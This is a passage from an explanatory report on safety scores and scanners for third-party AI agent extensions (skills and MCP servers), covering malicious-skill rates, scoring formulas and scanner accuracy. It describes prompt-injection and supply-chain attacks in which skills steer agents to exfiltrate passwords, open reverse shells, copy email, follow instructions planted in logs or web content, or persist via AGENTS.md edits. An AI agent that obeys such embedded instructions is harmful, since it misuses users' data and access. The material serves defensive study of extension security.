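# Whether numeric safety scores help users judge third-party agent extensions

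## What agent extensions are and what installing one permits

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that answers questions and also carries out tasks, such as editing files, running commands, searching the web and sending messages. An agent extension is a third-party add-on that gives the agent new instructions or tools. People find extensions in public catalogues called marketplaces, such as skills.sh and ClawHub, the catalogue for the open-source agent OpenClaw. Most extensions are written by people the user doesn't know. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) reports that no marketplace requires publishers to verify their identity, and that the major ones don't require a security review before a listing goes public.

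Many marketplaces offer scans of the extensions they list. A scanner is software that inspects an extension and reports signs of danger. Its result often appears beside the listing as a safety score, which is a single number, letter grade or colour. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes how ClawHub publishes reports from several scanners and skills.sh shows audits from three security companies. Users see the score when they are deciding whether to install an extension, and installing one can give a stranger extensive access without any permission request.

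### Skills, plugins and MCP servers

The plugins that ChatGPT offered from 2023 to 2024 were an early, restrictive kind of extension. The model could call only the operations on each plugin's fixed list, and the code ran on the plugin maker's servers, never on the user's machine. Every plugin also had to pass a review before it reached the store. Li and colleagues use these plugins as the baseline when they describe the weaker security of later designs. Few developers or users adopted plugins, and OpenAI shut them down in April 2024. People still use the word "plugin" loosely for many kinds of add-ons.

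An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard introduced in November 2024 for connecting agents to services. A calendar server might offer one tool that lists appointments and another that creates them, each with a structured description of its inputs. Some servers run on a company's computers, while others run on the user's own machine, with the user's access to it. People typically install these local servers straight from a public code repository that nobody has vetted.

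A skill is a folder that must contain a file of written instructions named SKILL.md and may also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) distinguishes a skill, which describes a whole workflow, from a tool, which performs a single operation such as reading a file. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. Several dozen agent products now accept it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Writing a skill takes no programming because the instructions are ordinary prose. That is much of the format's appeal, but also some of its danger, because the agent follows those instructions. Most of the marketplace measurements below concern skills.

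### One installation, step by step

A person who wants an agent to pull tables out of PDF files might find a skill for the job. The listing shows a description, the source and installation instructions. On ClawHub, it also shows a download count, stars and a summary of the scans. Installing the skill only copies its folder into a directory where the agent looks for skills. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that the user approves nothing beyond that copy.

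When the agent next starts, it loads the name and description of every skill in the directory into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before anything the user types. When the user later asks for the tables in an invoice, the model compares the request with the descriptions and picks the PDF skill. The agent then adds all of SKILL.md to the text the model is working from. Because the skill's author wrote the description, the author has a large influence on when the skill is used.

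If the instructions mention further files, the agent opens them as needed. If they call for a script, the agent runs it through the shell, the computer's command line. Li and colleagues stress that only the script's output comes back. The model never receives the script's code, so it can't detect what else the script did.

All of this happens inside the session the user already had open. An agent that runs directly on a laptop can typically read the user's documents, reach the internet, use the keys and accounts available in that session, and run commands as the user. The skill's text and scripts can now use all of these capabilities.

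Researchers describe what installation grants in two ways. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, write that installing a skill typically gives it the full privileges of the local user. Pandey and colleagues say that installation grants authority but no new privilege, because it changes who may direct the agent and not what the operating system allows. The second description is more exact, and the difference matters when designing an install screen. A phone can ask the user for access to the camera because it withholds the camera until the user agrees, whereas an agent usually has the access already, so there is nothing to withhold. Security researchers have long called the failure that can result a "confused deputy", meaning a program with legitimate powers that an outsider steers into misusing them.

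One exception is connecting an MCP server to an email account, which may require the user to hand over a new login. Another is that a skill's author can list tools in the header of SKILL.md. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that entry switches off the confirmation prompts for those tools but doesn't block any others. The agent's own access also differs by product. The same skill runs in an isolated environment on Anthropic's API, but with the user's full local access in Claude Code unless the user turns on its isolation modes.

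Many skills appear able to use this access. Of the 6,309 listings that Pandey and colleagues scanned, half contained evidence that they could run shell commands, 31% that they could send data over the network, and 13% that they could get at passwords and access keys. Xiong and Zhang (2026) report in *After the Party* that 85% of the ClawHub skills whose text they could read showed signs of some privileged capability. But their detector matches words and patterns, and it can count a skill just because its instructions contain a web address, so Pandey and colleagues' lower figures are probably more reliable.

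### Threat and exposure

A hypothetical skill named Kitchen Units converts recipes from cups to grams, which requires no access to files or the network. Near the end, its instructions tell the agent to back up the settings folder, which holds the user's cloud passwords, to a web address. Another hypothetical skill, Server Caretaker, was written by a careful engineer who hides nothing. It restarts services, reads logs, deletes old files and uses an administrator's key because maintaining a server involves all of these.

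Kitchen Units is a threat because there is evidence that its author means to do harm. There is no such evidence for Server Caretaker, but its exposure is large. Exposure is how much harm could follow from what an extension can reach, whatever its author intends. The agent could misread an instruction and delete the wrong directory, and an attacker who plants instructions in a log file might get the agent to follow them using the administrator's key.

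Real skills resemble both. Liu, Chen and colleagues found one named math-calculator that opened a reverse shell, a connection that gives an outsider a command line on the victim's machine, and an email skill that secretly copied every message to an attacker. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Snyk, reports that 17.7% of ClawHub skills take in untrusted outside content such as web pages or forum posts. Many of these skills are harmless by design, but anyone who can edit that content can try to hide instructions for the agent in it.

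Nobody should install Kitchen Units, whereas Server Caretaker may suit an administrator with a test machine but be a poor idea on a family laptop. Whether to install Server Caretaker therefore depends on facts about the user that a scan of the skill cannot provide. In the sample that Pandey and colleagues scanned, wide reach without any sign of malice was far more common than malice.

### How many extensions are malicious

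The marketplaces grew very fast. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, collected 42,447 skills from two catalogues in December 2025, and a month later Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 98,380 from the same two. By March 2026 Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, had gathered 238,180 distinct skills from three marketplaces and GitHub. Xiong and Zhang counted 33,399 listings on ClawHub in March and 65,175 in June, after which growth slowed. Yang and colleagues reported that another marketplace, SkillsMP, indexed over four million skill files in November, though this probably includes many copies.

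Estimates of the share of skills that are dangerous range from about one in a thousand to nearly one in two. The high estimates come from scanners whose flags nobody had checked, and the low ones from studies in which people reviewed suspicious skills by hand. Liu, Chen and colleagues used pattern matching to pick out 4,287 candidates, ran each in an isolated container with fake passwords as bait, and counted a skill as malicious only when two reviewers agreed on the evidence. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, scanned about 134,000 skills with a strict threshold and reviewed the 359 that their detector flagged.

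| Source | Skills examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplaces' own scans, in Holzbauer and colleagues | ClawHub, skills.sh, SkillsDirectory | A flag from the marketplace's scanners | 46.8%, 23%, 6% |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | Any of 14 risky patterns, careless or deliberate | 26.1% |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | A high-severity pattern, such as hidden instructions | 5.2% |
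| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | A critical-level finding from Snyk's scanner | 13.4% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | Malice that reviewers confirmed by hand | At least 1.9% (76 skills) |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | A threat score of 0.5 or more from an AI scanner | 5.4% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | Malicious behaviour in a test run, confirmed by two reviewers | 0.16% (157 skills) |
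| Etteib and colleagues | About 134,000 | Malice that reviewers confirmed among flagged skills | About 0.1% (131 skills) |

Much of the spread comes from differing definitions. A skill counts as vulnerable if it has a weakness or a careless practice, such as downloading a component without specifying a fixed version. About half of the skills behind the 26.1% figure showed nothing worse than that, and Liu, Wang and colleagues say the whole figure should be read as patterns that warrant review. When they examined their 87 highest-risk skills by hand, only 23 showed clear signs of malicious intent.

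Yang and colleagues give the clearest definitions. They call a skill malicious when its author intends harm, suspicious when the intent can't be determined, risky when the intent is legitimate but the behaviour could do damage, and benign otherwise. Liu, Chen and colleagues had confirmed 157 skills as malicious, but Yang and colleagues classified only 95 of them that way. The catalogues' maintainers had removed all 157 after their own review, so even careful reviewers can disagree about the same files.

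The hand-checked counts are best read as minimums. Liu, Chen and colleagues ran each skill for 60 seconds to see whether it misbehaved. They then rechecked a tenth of the candidates that had shown nothing in that run and judged 1.9% of them to be missed attacks, which would add about 80 skills if the rest were similar. Most of the other rechecked skills contained dormant code that the test had never triggered. Etteib and colleagues looked mainly for malicious instructions and largely excluded attacks in program code.

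The rate of malicious skills also varies, because one busy attacker can shift the figure for a whole catalogue. A single actor produced 54% of the 157 malicious skills, and *MalSkillBench* (2026) attributes 81% of 703 malicious skills from real marketplaces to two accounts. *SKILLLITE* (2026) repeats a report from the technology company Cisco of more than 800 malicious skills on ClawHub, roughly 20% of the registry. It seems reasonable to estimate that one or two skills in a thousand are confirmed malicious across broad catalogues, though the rate can be far higher in one marketplace during a campaign.

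Liu, Wang and colleagues cite an early study of MCP servers that found 7.2% were vulnerable and 5.5% had tool poisoning, an attack that hides instructions in a tool's description. The reliability of such rates depends on the detector's accuracy. In *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a security census of MCP servers, only 56% of a hand-checked sample of scanner findings were correct.

### What a flag or a score can tell a person

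The share of all extensions that are in fact harmful is the base rate. A scanner's sensitivity is the share of bad items that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good items that it leaves unflagged. Both can be high while most flags are wrong. The chance that a flagged item is really bad is

(base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)).

Liu, Wang and colleagues report that their scanner detects risky patterns with a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2%. The following example assumes that the same rates hold for malicious skills. In a catalogue of 100,000 skills, 160 of them malicious, the scanner would flag 132 of the malicious skills and about 5,800 skills that are not malicious. Only about one in 45 flagged skills would be malicious. If a campaign raised the share of malicious skills in the catalogue to 20%, 78% of flagged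 skills would be malicious. A user who sees a flag on a single listing cannot know which of these situations applies.

The absence of a flag needs to be interpreted with the same care. In the catalogue with 160 malicious skills, about one in 3,400 unflagged skills would be malicious, compared with one in 625 skills overall. The scan does lower the risk, but most of the reassurance comes from malicious skills being rare even before scanning.

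An accurate safety score can still fail to help, because a person has to act on it. It helps only if it improves discrimination, which means that people accept good extensions and refuse bad ones rather than becoming more cautious about all of them. Suppose people install 80% of the safe extensions they consider and 80% of the malicious ones. If a score cuts both rates to 40%, people are no better at telling the two apart, and a general warning at the top of the catalogue might have done as much. If the rate for malicious extensions falls to 20% while the rate for safe ones falls only to 75%, discrimination has improved. To show whether a score helps, an experiment must therefore count the safe extensions people turned down as well as the risky ones they avoided.

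### Conditions of meaningful consent

Installing an extension also means agreeing to what it will be able to do, so even an honest extension raises the question of whether the user's consent is meaningful. Consent is meaningful when the person has received the relevant information, understands it, has a real alternative, agrees to something specific, and can withdraw. Medical ethics and data-protection law set similar conditions.

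In December 2025, researchers at the security company Cato Networks showed that a skill that promised to make GIF images could silently download and run ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment, according to Liu, Wang and colleagues. Li and colleagues use the term "consent gap" for the mismatch between what users approve and what they permit. Users approve the description and whatever part of the instructions they happen to read, but this gives the skill permission to do anything the agent can do in every later session. The approval carries over even if the author changes the skill's contents.

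The information about a skill comes from its author, and the skill format has no mechanism for checking that the description matches the instructions. To understand what a skill does, a user would often have to read a folder of prose and code. Official guidance is to install skills only from trusted sources, but this is little help to a user trying to decide whether to trust a source. Users can always decline to install a skill, but they have a real alternative only if a similar skill with narrower reach exists or they can run the same one with less access.

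Approval to install a skill most clearly fails to be specific, since it covers both reading one PDF and erasing a home directory. Users can also only partly withdraw it. Deleting the skill's folder stops the agent from loading the skill, but does not retrieve data that has already left the machine. Many agents also read standing instructions at startup from files such as AGENTS.md, and a skill that has edited one of those files can keep affecting the agent's behaviour after the user deletes the skill.

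## How a safety score is made, and what the number leaves out

To produce a safety score, a scorer has to decide what to inspect, how serious each kind of finding is, how to combine the findings, and which totals earn which colour or grade. Scorers make these choices very differently, and many publish their methods. The published methods are good evidence of how a score is calculated, but much weaker evidence of how safe the extensions are, because many of the scorers are also promoting a product. Even if every finding behind a score were correct, combining them into one number would still discard information that a user needs.

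### What scorers inspect

Some scorers read an extension's files. NVIDIA's *SkillSpector*, an open-source scanner for skills, searches every file for 64 patterns, such as commands that download and run remote code or instructions hidden in invisible text. A newer guide, NVIDIA's *Scanning Agent Skills*, lists 68 patterns. A language model can then review the matches and discard false alarms, but the scanner never runs the skill. ClaudSkills, a catalogue that grades skills from A to F, examines only the text of SKILL.md, so a malicious script elsewhere in the folder would not lower the skill's grade.

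*Benchmarking Utility and Security of Agent Skills* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026) presents SkillTester, a service that runs each skill through probes. These are test tasks designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, such as opening files unrelated to the skill's job or leaking a password.

GitGenAI's *Trust Scorecard methodology* assigns a grade without inspecting any code. Up to 30 of the 100 points depend on who the publisher is, and the rest are for things like a long description, a fixed version, a conventional folder name and a recent check. GitGenAI states this limit and recommends using a code scanner as well.

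Many scores mix safety with general quality. Tank's *Audit Score*, which a skill registry shows before installation, gives six of its ten points for things like having a README and staying under 5 MB, and the other four depend on the security scan. One of the six requires the skill to declare at least one permission, so a skill that needs none can't score above 9. For MCP servers, SpiderRating's *We Rated 5,928 MCP Servers. Zero Scored an A* describes a score that is 38% description quality, 34% security analysis and 28% metadata, such as licences and tests.

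### From findings to a number

SkillTester sorts its probes into three groups: abnormal behaviour control, permission boundary and sensitive data protection. Each group's score is the percentage of its probes that the skill passed, and the security score is their plain average:

security score = (abnormal behaviour score + permission score + sensitive data score) ÷ 3

SkillTester labels a skill Pass only if its safety score is 100, Caution if it scores from 80 to just under 100, and Risky if it scores below 80. It measures usefulness separately, by running the same tasks with and without the skill, so high usefulness can't make up for failed security probes.

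The formula does not account for severity. Within one group, a careless log entry that fails a probe lowers the score as much as the theft of a live password. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the score reflects how consistently a skill passes their checks, and they describe their cut-offs as a starting point that still needs calibration.

Other scorers do weigh severity. ClaudSkills starts every skill at 100 and subtracts 25 points for a critical finding, 15 for a high one, 8 for a medium one and 3 for a low one. It halves the penalty when the pattern appears in a code block, on the assumption that the agent acts on the prose and treats the block as an example. It halves the penalty again for low-confidence rules. On NVIDIA's scale, a high score is bad. It starts at zero and adds 50, 25, 10 or 5 points depending on severity, with a multiplier of 1.3 for executable scripts. Neither scorer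 explains its ratios. NVIDIA's published points may also be incomplete, because its sample report gives 78 to a skill with two high-severity findings in a script, while the published points would give (25 + 25) × 1.3 = 65.

The exact weights sometimes make little difference to a score, and the rule for combining findings can matter far more. *SkillVetBench* (2026) has a language model rate five kinds of risk from 0 to 3, then uses a weighted sum to turn the ratings into a score out of ten. A skill named windows-control scored 8.0 with both the chosen weights and equal weights.

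### When one finding should decide

Kitchen Units, the hypothetical recipe converter, sends the user's cloud passwords to a stranger. Suppose SkillTester ran ten probes in each group and only one probe exposed the theft. The group scores would be 100, 100 and 90, which average 96.7. The label would be Caution, the same as for a skill that failed one trivial probe. More testing could raise the score to 98.3 if there were 20 probes in each group and still only one failure. If Kitchen Units failed half of the sensitive data probes, it would score 83.3 and keep the same label.

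The alternative is to base the result on the worst finding. The software project Rotifer gives an A only to skills with no critical or high-severity findings, and any critical finding also rules out a B or C. The Cisco tool documented in *Security scanner for Agent Skills packages* reports the highest severity it found, and labels a skill safe only if it found nothing high or critical. The table shows what Kitchen Units would receive if each scanner detected the theft in its instructions and rated it critical.

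| Scorer | How findings combine | Result for Kitchen Units |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Average of three groups, ten probes each | 96.7, Caution |
| ClaudSkills | Points subtracted from 100 | 75 |
| NVIDIA | Points added from 0, higher is worse | 50, CAUTION |
| Rotifer | Worst findings set the grade | Below C |
| *Security scanner for Agent Skills packages* | Highest severity | Critical, not safe |

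One weakness of a weighted average is that a component that fails completely can lower the total by no more than its own weight. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes a trust score built from the publisher's verified identity, the result of code analysis, community use and past incidents. If the analysis finds a critical violation, that component drops to zero, but a popular skill from a verified publisher keeps its points from the other three. *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for scoring whole agents, gives security only 8% of the weight, so an agent with no security at all could in principle score 92. To prevent this, it caps the total at 30 if security or either of two other essential components scores 29.9 or less.

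As a milder correction, *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) squares the severities for MCP servers, averages them, and then takes the square root. For one finding of severity 10 and nine of severity 1, the ordinary average is 1.9 and this method gives 3.3. The serious finding counts for more, but the nine trivial ones still pull the score far below 10.

Adding points creates the opposite problem, because several small findings can look like a large one. In Palo Alto Networks' *Risk Severity Calculations*, which covers AI agents in company software, three medium risks total 75 and one critical risk totals 100, and both totals get the label High.

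Scoring a skill by its worst finding avoids both problems, but a single false alarm can then decide the score. If a scanner applied 64 independent rules, and each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless skills, 47% of harmless skills would trigger at least one. For example, agentskill.sh's *security-scan* (2026) records a high-severity finding against a skill that checks an agent's settings for weaknesses, but the flagged line only names a weakness that the skill looks for. The catalogue subtracts points and displays 84, whereas a worst-finding rule would have marked the skill as high risk. Tessl's *security-scan* labels a skill of the same name Critical because of a suspicious download, though Tessl's copy may differ.

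A combination of the two rules seems better than either. Nethermind's *How Your Security Scan Score is Calculated* describes a code-auditing service that uses the worst open finding to set the score's range and the number of findings to set the position within it. A program with a high-severity finding scores between 10 and 69, however clean the rest of it is. Users can exclude findings they judge to be false, which raises the score immediately. SpiderRating likewise gives an F to any server with a critical vulnerability. These rules keep a severe finding visible and still allow comparison among extensions whose worst findings are equally severe.

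### What 85 means on different scales

Cut-offs turn the total into the word or colour that most users will notice first. According to agentskill.sh's *Security Dashboard*, the catalogue's installer warns the user when a score is below 50 and asks for explicit confirmation below 30. Oathe's *Trust Score*, another rating for skills, treats everything from 80 upwards as safe. An 85 has these meanings on five published scales:

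| Scorer | What the score measures | Meaning of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Share of security probes passed | Caution |
| agentskill.sh | Scan findings in 12 threat categories | Good, no warning |
| GitGenAI | Publisher, metadata and freshness | A, excellent |
| Oathe | Scan findings in six security dimensions | SAFE |
| NVIDIA | Points added for dangerous patterns | CRITICAL, DO NOT INSTALL |

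Higher scores are better on the first four scales but worse on NVIDIA's, so a user who has learned one of the four would misread NVIDIA's. A subtler problem is that an 85 can look equally good on two scales that measure unrelated things. GitGenAI's rules don't take the password theft into account, so Kitchen Units could earn 86 points, an A: 20 for coming from a public GitHub organisation, 25 for a well-written description and introduction, 16 for a fixed version of a single file, 15 for conventional naming and 10 for a recent check.

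A skill's score on agentskill.sh can drop to 50 before the installer warns anyone. The score also doesn't show whether the lost points matter. For example, agentskill.sh's *clawhub* (2026) shows a score of 90 for a skill with two medium-severity findings, both mentions of the hidden folder where the agent keeps its skills.

### Why published grades differ so much

SpiderRating gave none of 5,928 MCP servers an A. Cyber Craft's *We Scored 5,154 MCP Servers. Here's the Trust Distribution* reports that 98% of the servers tested live scored at least 60 out of 100. Skill catalogues tend to give high grades, and ClaudSkills' *We scanned 97,000 Claude Code skills for security risks* (2026) reports an A for nearly every skill.

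| Scorer | What it graded | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| SpiderRating | 5,928 MCP servers | No A, 74% C, 22% D or F |
| Cyber Craft | 118 running MCP servers | 98.3% at 60 or above, including 39% "Trusted" |
| ClaudSkills | 97,633 skills | 99.6% A |
| agentskill.sh | About 107,000 skills | 82% at 90 or above |
| Rotifer | 50 most-installed ClawHub skills | 88% A |

SpiderRating's weights explain why no server earned an A. An A requires 9.0 out of 10, and descriptions, which carry the most weight, average 3.13. A server with perfect security and metadata but an average description would score 7.4, a B. SpiderRating's tool for automatically rewriting descriptions raised their score from 3.1 to 7.5 in its tests. This adds about 1.7 points to the total without changing the code, which can be enough to turn a D into a C. Clear descriptions have some effect on security, since an agent that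 can't tell tools apart may pick a malicious one. But much of the grade measures descriptions, so a user who reads it as a verdict on the code will misinterpret it.

Cyber Craft's 98% covers a small and unusual group. The company's registry, CraftedTrust, had indexed 5,154 servers but tested only the 118 it could reach and query directly. Those servers averaged 76, while another 5,027 software packages, which it scored on signs such as documentation, popularity and recent updates, averaged 54. The company's own server received 81 and the label "Trusted" despite scoring zero for both code transparency and publisher trust, which together account for only 14 of the 100 points.

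ClaudSkills gives nearly every skill an A, which it describes as meaning that the scan found no risk patterns. Yet only 92.1% of the skills had no findings, so about 7,300 received an A despite having at least one. These include at least 700 of the 1,168 skills with a high-severity pattern, because too few skills received lower grades to include them all. Skills can keep an A because ClaudSkills discounts some findings. For example, a high-severity pattern in a code block lowers the score by only 7.5 points, to 92.5. Many of those discounts may be justified, but a user who sees only the letter can't tell a skill with discounted findings from one with none.

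These distributions are weak evidence about whether MCP servers are more dangerous than skills, or whether one catalogue is safer than another, because the scorers examined different things and set different thresholds.

### Threat and exposure in one number

Pandey and colleagues kept threat and exposure apart when they scanned 6,309 skill listings. Their scanner gave each listing a threat score, which made it suspicious from 0.5 and malicious from 0.7, and a separate exposure score from 0 to 10. They counted the listings in every combination:

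| Exposure level | Judged benign | Judged suspicious | Judged malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3,658 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 1,007 | 23 | 0 |
| High | 745 | 75 | 52 |
| Critical | 561 | 34 | 154 |
| All levels | 5,971 | 132 | 206 |

Every listing flagged as suspicious or malicious had at least medium exposure, but most listings at the top two exposure levels were benign (1,306, compared with 315 flagged).

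The scanner belongs to the researchers' company, no outsider has evaluated its verdicts, and the sample deliberately left out the most popular skills and the unused ones, so the exact counts deserve some caution. Missed threats are unlikely to explain the 1,306, however. The researchers read 140 randomly chosen benign listings in full and found no missed threat, which puts the miss rate below about 2.1% with 95% confidence, or at most about 125 of all the benign listings.

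Suppose a marketplace turned these results into one score with one warning threshold. If high exposure lowered the score enough to trigger a warning, the marketplace would warn about 1,644 listings, and 79% of those warnings would concern skills with no sign of malice. If exposure didn't affect the score, it would warn about only the 338 flagged listings, and the 1,306 benign skills with wide reach would look as safe as a style guide containing only writing advice.

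Changing the cutoff can't fix a score that combines threat and exposure, because threat is a reason for anyone to refuse an extension, while the right response to exposure depends on the user. A mid-range score could come from weak evidence of malice or from broad but legitimate access, and a reader couldn't tell which.

An average can mislead even when it covers only exposure. In the same sample, 3,128 listings scored zero for exposure and the rest averaged 6.81. Pandey and colleagues point out that the overall mean of 3.44 describes neither group.

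Some users can already see two conflicting labels on one skill. In a later scan of ClawHub's 50 most-installed skills, Rotifer compared its grades with an indicator based on OpenClaw's analysis. The indicator marked 17 skills as suspicious, including some that Rotifer had graded A, and marked one D-grade skill as OK. Showing both labels is awkward, but averaging them would hide the disagreement behind Bs and Cs.

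### Extensions that nobody has checked

A formula that starts at 100 and subtracts points for findings gives a perfect score to anything that hasn't been examined. Tank publishes a skill's first score before the security scan has finished and counts both scan-based checks as passed until then. A new skill can therefore show 10/10 for the five to ten seconds before the results arrive. Tank separately blocks skills with critical findings, but its code treats any missing result as a pass, so if the scan crashed, the perfect score would presumably remain.

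In the earlier example of a catalogue with 160 malicious skills, an unscanned skill was about five times as likely to be malicious as one that a scanner had checked and not flagged. Treating the two alike discards the information gained from the scan. It also lets an attacker avoid deductions by putting the harmful part where the scanner can't read it. NVIDIA says SkillSpector can't analyse text in images or encrypted or compiled code.

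Several scorers handle missing results better. Scorecard, a tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), rates the security practices of open-source projects and prints a question mark when a check has nothing to examine. The guardskills tool, listed on skills.sh, has a separate "unverifiable" verdict and advises the agent not to install such a skill unless the user explicitly allows it. Zhu's *We security-graded 117,854 AI agent skills. Here's what we found* reports that about 97,000 of the skills in one directory had no grade because they had fewer than five stars. The directory shows unknown skills in grey, and Zhu warns readers not to take that as "probably fine".

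A catalogue should also disclose when it has exempted an extension from scanning. According to *Skill Security Guidelines*, one catalogue lets verified accounts of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google skip its scans. This may be a sensible use of staff and computing time, but users are then relying on the publisher's reputation, and a high scan score would mislead them into thinking the extension had been scanned.

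### The case for a single number

Someone choosing among 20 PDF skills can't study ten separate results for each. *AgentAudit* gives this as the reason for its combined score, and it keeps the ten component scores available for diagnosis. Wang and colleagues make simplicity for the user a design principle of SkillTester, citing research on interfaces that show a summary first and details on request. A person who can't read code may learn nothing from a report of a subprocess call on line 40, but can quickly compare a 60 with a 95.

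A fixed formula also gives the same finding the same weight in every extension, whereas a person skimming reports may be swayed by whichever one contains the most alarming words. Scores help marketplace staff decide which skills to review first, since they can't review 100,000 by hand. *SkillVetBench* recommends its continuous score for this kind of sorting and uses severity bands for decisions.

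Averaging also has a statistical advantage, but only when the ratings measure the same quality. If five reviewers rate how clear a skill's instructions are, their individual errors partly cancel, and the average is probably more reliable than any one rating. Password theft and a missing README are separate problems, and a good README doesn't make the theft less harmful.

OpenSSF, which scans a million open-source projects every week, likewise warns that readers can't tell from a combined score what a project does or doesn't do, because many different sets of results produce the same number. Since version 5, its Scorecard tool has also offered structured results, so a user with one firm requirement, such as that the project is not abandoned, can test for that alone. A marketplace could similarly average only the checks where a strong result on one makes up for a weak result on another. A fatal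 finding would override the average, and the marketplace would still have room in a search result to show the extension's reach and any unchecked files beside the score.

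## How often the scans behind the scores are right

A rule that lets one fatal finding override the average helps users only if the finding is correct. This is hard to check because nobody has a complete list of bad extensions. Researchers have instead compared scanners with one another and with human reviewers, tested scanners on known attacks, and scanned the same files twice.

### Scanners that rarely agree

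*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners' results for 67,453 skills, almost all of those public on ClawHub at the end of May 2026. The first scanner, VirusTotal, checks files against about 70 antivirus engines. The second, ClawHub's static analysis, searches text and code for risky patterns without running anything. The third was NVIDIA's SkillSpector, with its language model switched on.

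VirusTotal flagged 7.8% of the skills, static analysis 6.6% and SkillSpector 48.7%. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, but 81.9% of these had a flag from only one. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total.

Two scanners will agree on many skills by chance. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

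Kappa equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Static analysis and SkillSpector gave the same result for 55.1% of skills, but two scanners flagging skills at random at the same rates (6.6% and 48.7%) would agree on 51.1%. Their kappa is therefore (0.551 − 0.511) ÷ (1 − 0.511), or 0.08. Across the three pairs of scanners, kappa ranged from 0.045 to 0.082.

Some of this disagreement was unavoidable. SkillSpector flags so many more skills that its kappa with static analysis could not have exceeded about 0.14, even if it had flagged everything static analysis did. But VirusTotal and static analysis flag similar numbers of skills, and their kappa was only 0.054 when it could have reached about 0.9.

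Koc and colleagues conclude that the scanners check for different things. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub's final review classified as malicious, VirusTotal flagged 72.8% and SkillSpector 6.8%. Of the 25,504 classified as suspicious, VirusTotal flagged 12.7% and SkillSpector 75.3%. Antivirus engines mostly find known malware in bundled files, while SkillSpector often reports wide powers or poor disclosure, which are closer to exposure than to threat. For example, SkillSpector gave a risk score of 100 to a skill that openly copies meeting notes to local files using the user's existing login. ClawHub's review classified the same skill as clean, and Koc and colleagues consider both results correct.

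This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that the flags are right. Scanners that made many random errors would also disagree often. ClawHub's final verdicts came from a language model that had seen the scanners' results, so a verdict may match a scanner only because the scanner influenced it. Koc and colleagues, who work for OpenClaw and NVIDIA, acknowledge that no human checked these verdicts.

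Disagreement is common on other marketplaces too. Holzbauer and colleagues compared how many skills each scanner failed in March 2026, adding Cisco's scanner and a GPT-5.3 prompt of their own to the scanners that the marketplaces used:

| Scanner | Failed on ClawHub | Failed on skills.sh |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's scanner | 41.9% | Not used |
| GPT-5.3 prompt | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| VirusTotal | 36.2% | Not used |
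| Cisco | 16.7% | 14.0% |
| Agent Trust Hub | Not used | 13.8% |
| Snyk | Not used | 7.7% |
| Socket | Not used | 3.8% |

On skills.sh, 27,111 skills had results from all five scanners. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but 6,032 of those had a flag from only one scanner and just 33 had flags from all five.

Holzbauer and colleagues then used a language model to check whether the surrounding GitHub project explained the behaviour in 2,887 cases that both Cisco's scanner and the GPT-5.3 prompt had flagged. Only 15 cases, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. Two researchers inspected 18 of the flagged projects and judged all of them benign. Many of the flags were probably false alarms, but 18 is a small sample, and an attacker could pass this check by hiding a malicious skill in a respectable-looking project.

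### What two reviewers found

Xiong and Zhang compared ClawHub's scanners with the judgement of human reviewers. In June 2026, 61,990 listings had clear results from all three scanners: VirusTotal, static analysis and a scanner that uses a large language model (LLM). The scanners disagreed on 23,702 of them. The reviewers needed the exact files that the scanners had examined, but only 276 listings matched an archive from March file for file.

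From this pool, Xiong and Zhang sampled 80 skills with at least one flag and 100 with none. Two annotators, with seven and five years' experience, judged each skill without seeing the scanners' results and then resolved their disagreements by discussion. They flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that warranted human review, such as a risk to privacy or money. Access to sensitive data or commands was not enough by itself. They flagged 69 skills and passed 111.

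The table compares the scanners with these judgements. Precision is the share of a scanner's flags that the annotators agreed with, and the brackets give 95% intervals.

| Scanner | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM scanner | 67.4% (56.1–78.2) | 61.1% (52.9–70.2) | 81.3% (76.1–86.7) |
| Static analysis | 74.8% (57.3–91.9) | 21.7% (16.5–27.3) | 95.4% (92.0–98.6) |
| VirusTotal | 50.7% (38.9–62.6) | 25.1% (19.4–31.1) | 84.5% (81.0–87.7) |

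Xiong and Zhang weighted the sample so that these rates describe the pool of 276 skills. The pool includes only skills whose files hadn't changed since March, so the rates don't represent ClawHub as a whole. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to VirusTotal, because it looks for malware and the annotators flagged many other concerns.

The annotators would have flagged 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged. The published rates imply that about 39% of the whole pool deserved a flag, so a clean result from all three scanners lowered the chance of a problem only from 39% to 24%.

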